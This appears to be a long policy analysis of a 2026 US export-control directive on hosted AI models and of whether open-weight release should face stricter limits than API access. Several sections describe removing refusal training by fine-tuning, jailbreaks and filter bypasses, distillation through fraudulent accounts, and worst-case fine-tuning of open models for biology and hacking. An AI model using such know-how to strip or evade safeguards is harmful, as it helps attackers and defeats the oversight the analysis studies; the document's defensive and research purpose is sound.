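On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says the administration had extended its restrictions to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) instead describes a government request, which the company accepted, though it objected that such a process should not become the long-term default. DW also reported that OpenAI agreed to a White House request.

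OpenAI's description is more accurate. None of these accounts mentions an is-informed letter or a licence requirement for GPT-5.6, so the government did not extend the export controls to it in any legal sense.

It is less clear how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was taking part. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) relayed a report that chief executive Sam Altman had told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. Both accounts can be true. Case-by-case approval would have worked much like a licence. OpenAI also knew what had happened to Anthropic after that company turned down a request two weeks earlier.

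### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute that authorizes the EAR. That section lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

He also cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for particular exports of any item subject to the EAR. BIS can do this if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, or to those services' activities.

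Both provisions concern exports and similar transfers of controlled items. To apply them to a hosted model, the government has to show that the model is a controlled item and that giving someone access to it is a transfer. Mayer Brown calls both positions novel.

### Whether a model is technology

The EAR defines technology as information needed for some other item. The letter named the two models as controlled but, according to Mayer Brown, did not identify the items for which they supplied information. The definition lists "models" among its examples, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and does not refer to AI models.

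Rozenshtein, writing before the text of the letter became public, distinguished between controls on a model's weights, its outputs and access to it. The weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign engineers, possibly including some needed to fix the problem, rather than ordinary customers. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading US laboratories at up to 70 per cent, although some of them are citizens or permanent residents, who would not count as foreign persons.

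An output might also count as technology under the EAR. If Fable 5 told a user how to operate an attack program that the regulations control, the answer could be information necessary for using that program, and the user would plainly have received it. This reading fits the remark about technology in the 2014 opinion. But it supports controlling dangerous answers, and would justify stopping all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers.

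Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a further difficulty because the letter did not mention outputs. It also argues that potential access to answers the model has not yet produced is not enough for a release.

### Whether access is a release

Sharing something with a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export only if it reveals technology or source code. Fable 5 users never see the model's weights, source code or design. The Harvard Law Review essay therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange of messages as a release of the model.

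The essay expects the government to answer that competitors can use API access for distillation. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this. The essay responds with an analogy to object code, which the deemed export rule excludes even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it.

The analogy between recovering source code and distilling a model is limited, because recovering source code is slow and unreliable, whereas developers routinely use distillation and it can transfer much of a model's ability. But distillation does not reproduce the original weights, and a lawyer who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract is not distilling anything. If distillation were the concern, a limit on bulk querying would address it without cutting off every foreign user.

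For a customer in Toronto or Berlin, the government can't rely on the deemed export rule and has to show that Anthropic sends the model out of the country. The 2014 opinion directly contradicts that claim. BIS can change its interpretation, but the June letter applied a new interpretation to one company while the old opinions remained on the BIS website for everyone else.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the published exclusion, since Fable 5 was so widely available. This is unconvincing because Fable 5's customers could not obtain the model itself or pass it on.

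### A military-intelligence rule for every country

Section 744.22 applies to military intelligence in a limited set of countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every destination and every foreign person. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he explained that users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear some basis, but knows of no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement because of it.

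The government's best defence is the risk of "diversion". A Russian officer could reach Fable 5 through an account in Portugal, so blocking only Russian addresses would achieve little. That argument has some force for a service without physical borders. But if the risk of diversion were enough to justify a restriction, the list of countries would be meaningless, because somebody in any country might pass an item on. The directive was also badly designed to stop diversion, since it let US citizens keep using the models and, as R Street noted, did not prevent them from forwarding the answers abroad.

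Section 4817 is a more natural basis for a worldwide control because it concerns a kind of technology rather than a particular foreign user. The government would still have to prove that API access is an export.

US law does regulate some online services directly. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia cover certain cloud-based services, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out, and BIS reminded cloud providers in 2009 that they might need a Treasury licence. But those sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), not ECRA. IEEPA covers a wider range of dealings but exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

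The letter also set no capability threshold. It named two products, and according to Rozenshtein the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, to publish the technical parameters that concern it. Every developer would then know the threshold and could test a model against it before release instead of waiting for a letter.

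### Legion LegalTech v. United States

A customer challenged the directive in court before Anthropic did. Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to vacate the directive and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

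Legion argues that the directive exceeded ECRA and interfered with its contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argues that Fable 5 falls under IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. ECRA has no such exemption, so this second argument is weaker if the court decides that ECRA alone supports the directive. The claim that the directive exceeded ECRA matters more because Congress exempted most decisions under that statute from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. A challenger therefore generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

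Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and no court appears to have ruled on whether they were lawful. The government can argue that the case is moot, since Legion has its model back. Legion's best reply is that Lutnick expressly kept the option of reimposing the controls. If the court dismisses the case as moot, the next company to receive such a letter will have no decision to rely on.

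### The Remote Access Security Act and the November chip rule

The Remote Access Security Act would address the gap left by the BIS opinions by amending ECRA so that BIS could regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and Mayer Brown described it as still pending on 30 June.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. The bill is reasonable evidence of how the House understood the law, but it does not prove what ECRA means, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt and only one chamber had voted on this one. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), described the directive as apparently a significant new use of export controls that raised important questions for the AI industry.

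BIS has since restricted some remote computing without deciding whether access is an export. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips need a licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains. Chips are physical goods subject to the EAR, so BIS can control how their owners use them. A data centre may therefore need permission to rent these chips to a Chinese developer, even though the developer never receives them.

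BIS anticipated this method in its 2009 opinion. A licence exception for exporting computers then barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, even remotely. BIS said the restriction still applied to an exported computer if its new owner used it to provide an unregulated service. It exempted clouds in which nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. The operator of a modern data centre can usually identify a customer who rents thousands of chips under a long contract.

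The November rule limits the computing power that Chinese companies can rent for their own models, whereas the June directive was meant to stop foreign users from getting answers from an American model. A person in Shanghai with one account on a US chatbot uses very little computing power, so a threshold based on the amount supplied is a poor way to control that person's access.

### Why a published model would have escaped

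Suppose a US company offers Model X, the imaginary hacking model, only through an API. Under the reading of the law that Lutnick adopted in June, the Commerce Department could stop all foreign use within hours by sending the company a letter. If the company had posted the weights on an open website the day before, they would count as published and would no longer be subject to the EAR. Section 744.22(b) covers only items subject to the EAR, so the letter would have no legal effect on the weights.

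A letter that arrived before the upload would raise a harder question. The weights would still be subject to the EAR, but under BIS's 2016 guidance, making technology public does not need a licence. The company would be relying on informal guidance, like the cloud opinions that did not protect Anthropic.

After a model's weights were published, the government would keep some powers, such as enforcing the rules against helping foreign weapons programmes and controlling the chips that run the model. But it could not repeat what it did with Fable 5, when a letter to one company ended all use within hours and a second letter restored it.

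The Remote Access Security Act would probably widen this difference. It covers remote access to items subject to the EAR, so it would give BIS clear authority over access to a model that its developer keeps private. Published weights are not subject to the EAR, so the Act would not cover access to a copy of Model X on someone else's server unless BIS treated it as remote access to the chips running the model.

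In June the law was therefore strictest on hosted models, which the developer could still monitor, repair and withdraw. This results from how the EAR define their jurisdiction, and no official has defended it by arguing that hosted models are more dangerous.

### How foreign developers responded

On 13 June, the day after Anthropic shut down its models, Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 and promoted it as one that companies anywhere could run on their own hardware. It released the weights three days later. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* recounts that Z.ai's founder complained publicly about the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models". Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana AI advertised Fugu Ultra, a system that coordinates several models, as free from the risk of export controls.

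Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was a coincidence. They may be right about the marketing, but the models themselves cannot have been a response to the directive. A model like GLM-5.2 takes a long time to train, so Z.ai must have been preparing it well before Lutnick sent his letter. The directive gave these developers a selling point, and perhaps a reason to bring an announcement forward.

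Usage figures need similar care. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before June, and low prices are an obvious explanation. According to R Street, GLM-5.2 costs roughly a fifth as much as leading US models.

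The evidence about incentives is stronger. A foreign bank or hospital that built its systems on Fable 5 lost the model for 18 days through no fault of its own. One running downloaded weights could not have lost access this way. Some European lawmakers called the US power a "kill switch" and used the episode to argue for European AI. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate". Palantir sells software that can run such models, so it stood to gain from this advice, but customers could reach the same conclusion on their own.

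Customers who switch to Chinese open-weight models may still depend on a government for future versions. R Street reports that Beijing appears to be considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. Under such limits, foreign companies would keep their existing copies of GLM-5.2 but might not get a successor to it.

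## Which safeguards survive the release of weights

Anthropic was able to withdraw two models from every customer on 12 June 2026 because the customers had never held the weights. Withdrawal is one of several safeguards that work only when the model runs on the provider's servers. Others are part of the weights and are copied with them, but most of these have proved easy to remove.

### Safeguards on the server and in the file

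Refusal training adjusts a model's weights so that the model declines harmful requests. Every downloaded copy therefore includes this training, but according to AISI, people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. Bengio and colleagues expect many users to lack the skill or motive to do this, and worry mainly about determined attackers.

Refusals can also have gaps before anyone tampers with the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model with 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. The model refused most of them, even with the addition of public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. Honest security researchers do the same work, so it is hard to tell from the task alone who is asking. CAISI treats these results as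 a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, since anyone running it on their own machines can bypass the refusals entirely.

A developer can publish a filter for requests and answers alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch it on.

| Safeguard | Where it works | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Remains until a user removes it |
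| Filtering of training data | In the weights | Remains, and takes more work to undo |
| Filters on requests and outputs | On the provider's servers | Users can run the model without them |
| Account checks | At sign-up | At most one check, before the download |
| Monitoring | In the provider's records | The developer sees nothing |
| Suspension | On the provider's servers | Existing copies keep working |
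| Later repair | On the provider's servers | Helps only users who install the new version |

The server-side safeguards are stronger together than separately. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of request, so it tries to make the remaining ones take so much time and effort to develop that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. An imperfect filter can be good enough if the provider keeps records and can close accounts. An attacker with a downloaded model can take as long as they like, because the provider can neither see the attempts nor cut off access.

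### One model under two names

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with different safeguards for different users.

When version 5 of Fable came out, its filters screened for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. If a filter detected one, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. In Anthropic's own hacking tests, with the filters set to block requests outright and nobody trying to evade them, Fable made no progress. The biology filter was deliberately broad and diverted most questions on the subject, including harmless ones.

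The Project Glasswing partners who used Mythos 5 got it without the hacking filters. Anthropic planned a third version for a small number of biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry filters off but the hacking filters on. A scientist could use this version to design proteins without getting a tool for breaking into networks.

The arrangement has since become more elaborate. SecurityWeek described an intermediate level that gives vetted organisations reduced safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models for authorised security work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that the company had built Mythos 5 into its security product. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing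 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

For ordinary users, the filters have little effect on most work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6 per cent for Fable and 75.3 per cent for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards intervened. Customers lose some privacy because Anthropic keeps Mythos users' requests and answers for 30 days by default. It is preparing a system that would instead monitor records in the customer's own storage, though the model would still run on servers the customer does not control.

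Anthropic could not reproduce these levels of access by releasing weights. If it published Fable's weights and sent Mythos's only to vetted organisations, both groups would receive the same model. Anyone could run Fable without its filters and remove any refusals trained into the weights, which would give them Mythos.

A developer could come closer to a safeguard that survives release by training a second model without the dangerous material and publishing only that one. The developer would have to pay for another training run, and the safeguard would hold only if other people could not add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the published model.

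### OpenAI's test of the worst case

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested what outsiders could do with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could train a finished model further but not build one from scratch. They then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own training tools.

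The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. It then refused almost none of them, and its general ability did not decline. Next, they tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

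The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. It could not match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1, an open model.

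Training the model on hacking achieved little. The improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and in simulated networks every version scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. In most failures, the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early, problems that had little to do with security.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the altered model stayed below the High threshold, and the researchers concluded that gpt-oss added only a small marginal risk. Their comparison probably overstated that risk, because they did not give the rival open models the same dangerous training. However, they may have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become, since they used fairly small datasets and simple tools. They also pointed out that if releases are judged by marginal risk, a series of open models, each only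 slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

The hacking result is a poor guide to newer models. Z.ai's fine-tuning of GLM-5.3, for instance, more than doubled the model's score on ExploitBench. If gpt-oss failed mainly because it lacked general skills, a model that has those skills may gain much more from the same kind of training. A developer therefore needs to repeat the worst-case test for each major release.

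### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of biology in several of the datasets it used to train gpt-oss. This had no clear effect. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed much more. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model. For the others, a program flagged every document that contained at least two terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, or about 8 per cent of the main training set. A milder version used a classifier to restore some of the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

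The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. They did much worse on questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons, and no better than chance on the harder version of that test.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on about 305 million tokens of the relevant scientific text, in 10,000 steps that each adjusted the weights once. The filtered models resisted this training far better than models protected by earlier methods, which suppress dangerous knowledge after training and typically fail within a few hundred steps. Those methods can even fail by accident, as one leading method did when the researchers fine-tuned a model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The same articles did not affect the filtered models. A likely reason is that suppressed knowledge is still in the weights, whereas a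 filtered model has to learn it for the first time.

The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips and used roughly one token for every 1,800 in the original training data. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could have afforded far more. The study therefore shows that filtering makes an attack more expensive, but it doesn't show that filtering would stop a well-funded group.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Combining filtering with a method that suppresses knowledge after training helped, but no combination withstood every attack they tried. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can easily look up the missing information may not gain much from having a model relay it.

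These were small models, and the tests measured what the models knew, not how much they could help someone in a laboratory. Filtering would also be harder to apply to hacking. A developer can drop most papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful product, but the skills for attacking software overlap heavily with those for writing and repairing it. Filtering also has to happen before training, so a developer that discovers the danger in a finished model has to train another one.

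### Tamper resistance in 2026

Reviews published in 2026 suggest that protection added after training is still weak. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that when outside teams test the best methods for making a model forget something, the methods resist only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. In November, Tse and colleagues wrote that existing safeguards typically fail when testers try all the kinds of changes a user could make. Özcan and colleagues also call built-in safeguards early-stage, though they want developers to invest in them.

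The evidence is thin partly because few developers publish any. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tests of tampering. Researchers also lack shared tools for running such tests and have studied some kinds of tampering much less than others. If a developer describes its weights as tamper-resistant, a regulator should ask which attacks it tried and how much it spent on them.

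Tse and colleagues recommend assessing every version that others might make from a released model. Suppose the developer of Model X, the imaginary hacking model, publishes a protected version that completes 10 of the 100 tasks. If a competent team can raise that to 52 with a million dollars of fine-tuning, a threshold of 50 should apply to the higher score, at least if the law is meant to cover attackers with that much money.

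### How API safeguards fail

Safeguards on hosted models can be bypassed too. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Amazon's researchers then found the narrower bypass that led to the June directive. Anthropic could install a new filter against it for all users at once, but could not take back any answers attackers had already obtained.

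Distillation is harder to stop because each request may be harmless. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at Graphistry, a security software company, suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has similarly accused Moonshot over Anthropic's technology. The Decoder thought the weak hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave this accusation some support. A student model would learn little about hacking from a teacher whose filters blocked such answers. But a developer that had concentrated on other skills could get the same results, so they are weak evidence of distillation.

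An open-weight release by one company can also weaken another company's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can study an open model without a provider watching them and find flaws that also exist in similar closed models.

Theft of the weights would defeat the safeguards most completely. Fable's filters are separate from its weights, so a thief who copied the weights would have the abilities of Mythos.

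### How many months open models are behind

Researchers estimate how long keeping weights private delays the spread of a model's abilities by matching a new open model to an older closed model with similar abilities and counting the months between their releases.

AISI compared GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, with earlier Claude models. On 70 short hacking tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had previously found gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

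Other comparisons cover more subjects. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, summarises several estimates based on indexes of many benchmarks in *Open-weight models*. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports on a CAISI test from April 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

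| Source | What it measured | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
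| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

These figures do not show a clear trend. Epoch AI found a longer gap in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The difference between scores on public and private benchmarks suggests that some open models look better than they are, perhaps because their developers trained them with the public tests in mind. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on its private programming test, although Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 above Opus 4.7.

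The gap can be much shorter for a single skill. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and CAISI scored it at 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench. In August, Z.ai reported 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3. The two used different set-ups, and Z.ai's gave GLM-5.2 a slightly higher score than CAISI's did, but an open model came close to Mythos Preview on this benchmark in about four months.

Full attacks on a network are more demanding. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. But it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. That success rate might be enough for a criminal with many possible victims. However, the simulation had no defenders, and on a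 real network the nine failures could set off alarms.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports that at the end of 2025 no publicly evaluated model could solve any of the long attack scenarios in one of the company's tests. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3, released that July, has also solved some.

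### What the delay is worth

All these gaps are for models that open developers have already matched, so they cannot be used to predict how long the next match will take. AISI warns that its figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

The delay also depends on who keeps the weights private. The measured gap is a reasonable estimate of the delay if the developer of the best closed model withholds its weights, but not if the company withholding them has close rivals that publish theirs. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and Moonshot planned to publish the stronger Kimi K3 by 27 July. If Z.ai had kept its weights private, the public would have waited only about six weeks for an open model with greater hacking ability.

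The tests also run closed models with their server-side safeguards off, which most people cannot do. Someone who asks Fable for help with an attack gets an answer from a weaker model or no answer, whereas GLM-5.2 will attempt the work. An open model may therefore already be the most useful one for a would-be attacker without vetted access, even though it is months behind the closed models.

Hardware requirements can further delay people with little money. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, far too many for a home computer. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards trailed the best models by a year or less.

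AISI calls the gap "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have tools of similar quality. But a repair helps only once people have installed it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them.

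Some defenders can act much faster than others. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. A browser maker can easily fix a flaw and send users the update within six months, while a hospital may need years to replace an old scanner that no longer gets updates.

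## Whether open release should meet a stricter threshold than API access

Private weights give defenders a head start of a few months, and a law could make developers keep dangerous models private for at least that long. The argument for treating release more strictly than API access has five premises:

1. A model above the capability threshold could help somebody do grave harm.
2. Safeguards on an API lower that risk.
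3. Those safeguards do not persist in released weights.
4. Nobody can undo a release.
5. Withholding the weights keeps the ability from people who would misuse it.

Together, these premises imply that publishing a model is riskier than selling access to it. A stricter threshold for release is justified only if this extra risk outweighs what people lose without the weights. Critics in 2026 mostly dispute that withholding weights works and emphasize those losses, but some people also dispute the other premises.

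### The likelihood of grave harm

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, doubts that a powerful hacking model is bad for safety on balance. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Skilled teams could already break into almost any organisation, and AI tools for deceiving people have not transformed crime in the few years they have existed. These points are reassuring about skilled attackers, but less so about people who could not break into a network without help.

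Little actual harm has been documented. Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026), an article on a hosting company's blog, reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. Lambert was less sure by the end of the month, when *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise.

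Neither observation settles much. Closed models find flaws too, and the people who disclose flaws are usually defenders. The lack of attributed attacks is also weak evidence, because no provider keeps records of what a downloaded model does. Axios reported in August that researchers at Dream, a security company, had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. In any case, the premise is only that such a model *could* help cause grave harm, and because release is irreversible, the rule has to apply before any harm happens.

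### Whether API safeguards do enough

API safeguards do fail. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes people who abused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A provider that admits that many fraudulent accounts will probably admit some criminals too.

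But Anthropic could write its report only because it could see what those customers were doing. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this visibility deterred attackers, because using a leading model risked exposing their methods and targets. GLM-5.2 removed that risk. If he is right, an API can improve safety even with mediocre filters, as long as attackers fear the provider's records.

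MacCarthy points out that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, by distillation or fine-tuning, but both are harder when a provider can close their accounts.

### What a decision makes permanent

Hardly anyone disputes that release is irreversible. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of 24 July defending open models, concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

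Holding a model back can have lasting effects too. Hedlin warns that the United States will cede the global ecosystem to China unless it makes safer open-weight models a national priority. A company in Jakarta that has built its products on a Chinese model may not switch when an American one arrives a year later.

Withholding a model's weights is less permanent than publishing them, because a developer that withholds a model in March can publish it in June, with three more months of evidence. Thinking Machines expects some withheld models to become less risky as defences improve. Economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open the option value of waiting, and it depends on the developer or somebody else using the time to learn something.

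### Marginal risk

The premise that withholding works is the most vulnerable of the five, because a developer can withhold only its own model. If an equally capable model is already online, withholding another protects nobody. This is the idea behind marginal risk. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* traces the concept's role in the policy debate to a brief that Rishi Bommasani and colleagues published at Stanford in December 2023.

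Let *H*(*S*) be the harm to expect when people have access to a set *S* of models, tools and publications. The marginal risk of releasing a model *m* is then:

*H*(*S* + *m*) − *H*(*S*)

The answer depends heavily on what *S* contains. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the study that President Biden's 2023 order had called for, counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

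- it is greater when a model's weights are widely available than when they are private;
- it is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to fall within the order's definition;
- it comes from future releases, over and above the models whose weights are already public.

Model X, the imaginary hacking model, completes 52 of 100 tasks with its refusals removed, but only 4 with them in place. The best open model completes 40. Publishing Model X's weights would let the public complete 48 more tasks than they can through the API, but only 12 more than they can with the best open model. Because a risk must meet all three conditions to count as marginal, the smallest difference determines whether it does. If an open model already completed the same 52 tasks, Model X would add no marginal risk under this definition, however dangerous it was.

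NTIA meant the test to stop the government from treating open models more harshly than comparable technology. It cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

Marginal risk also varies with the attacker. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* notes that a state such as China may already have powerful closed models, whereas smaller groups depend more on open ones. A release could therefore greatly increase what a ransomware gang can do, even if it adds nothing to an intelligence service's abilities.

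The R Street Institute argues that restricting access to a model does not prevent others from gaining the same ability. Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results by running several older open-weight models on the same code. These results are a reason not to be overconfident in access restrictions. But it is easier to find flaws in code where another model has just found some, and finding a flaw is easier than building a working attack on it.

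Delaying a model's open release can be worthwhile even if rivals will catch up. Suppose that publishing Model X would cause $30 million of extra damage and bring $20 million of benefits each month until someone else publishes an equally capable model. Withholding it for a year would save a net $120 million, and withholding it for six months would save $60 million. Even the shorter delay is worthwhile unless reviewing the model costs more than the delay saves. If the monthly benefits exceeded the damage, no delay would be justified. The size of the gap between open and closed models therefore affects how much is at stake, but it doesn't determine whether a delay would do more good than harm.

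### From the 2024 advice to the 2026 models

NTIA published its report in July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments. It found that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It was unsure about hacking, but thought the main near-term risk might be more effective phishing and similar deception. NTIA's *Recommendations* concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restricting weights or to show that restrictions would never be justified.

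The agency therefore advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. Officials were to choose indicators for each danger, set a threshold for each and decide in advance how they might respond. One possible response was to let the public use certain models only through a provider's servers, which would treat open release more strictly than API access. NTIA thought this restriction would heavily burden open development and should require significant evidence.

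NTIA told officials to watch the best closed models as an early warning and to measure the "policymaking runway", the time before open models gain the same capabilities. Restrictions work best when imposed within that period. NTIA admitted that, without this monitoring, officials might see evidence of danger only after developers had released the weights.

For hacking, much of the missing evidence has come from the 2026 models, first Mythos Preview in April and then GLM-5.3 in August. Donweb's article reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which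 competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the British and American government institutes have also found that the gap between open and closed models is short and that refusals are easily removed.

GLM-5.3 appears to have met all three of NTIA's conditions when it was released. The downloadable weights gave users more than a guarded API did, the model's ability to build attacks went well beyond what a search engine offers, and no earlier open model was as good. The government had about four months of lead time and spent part of it designing a review that, by most accounts, excludes open models.

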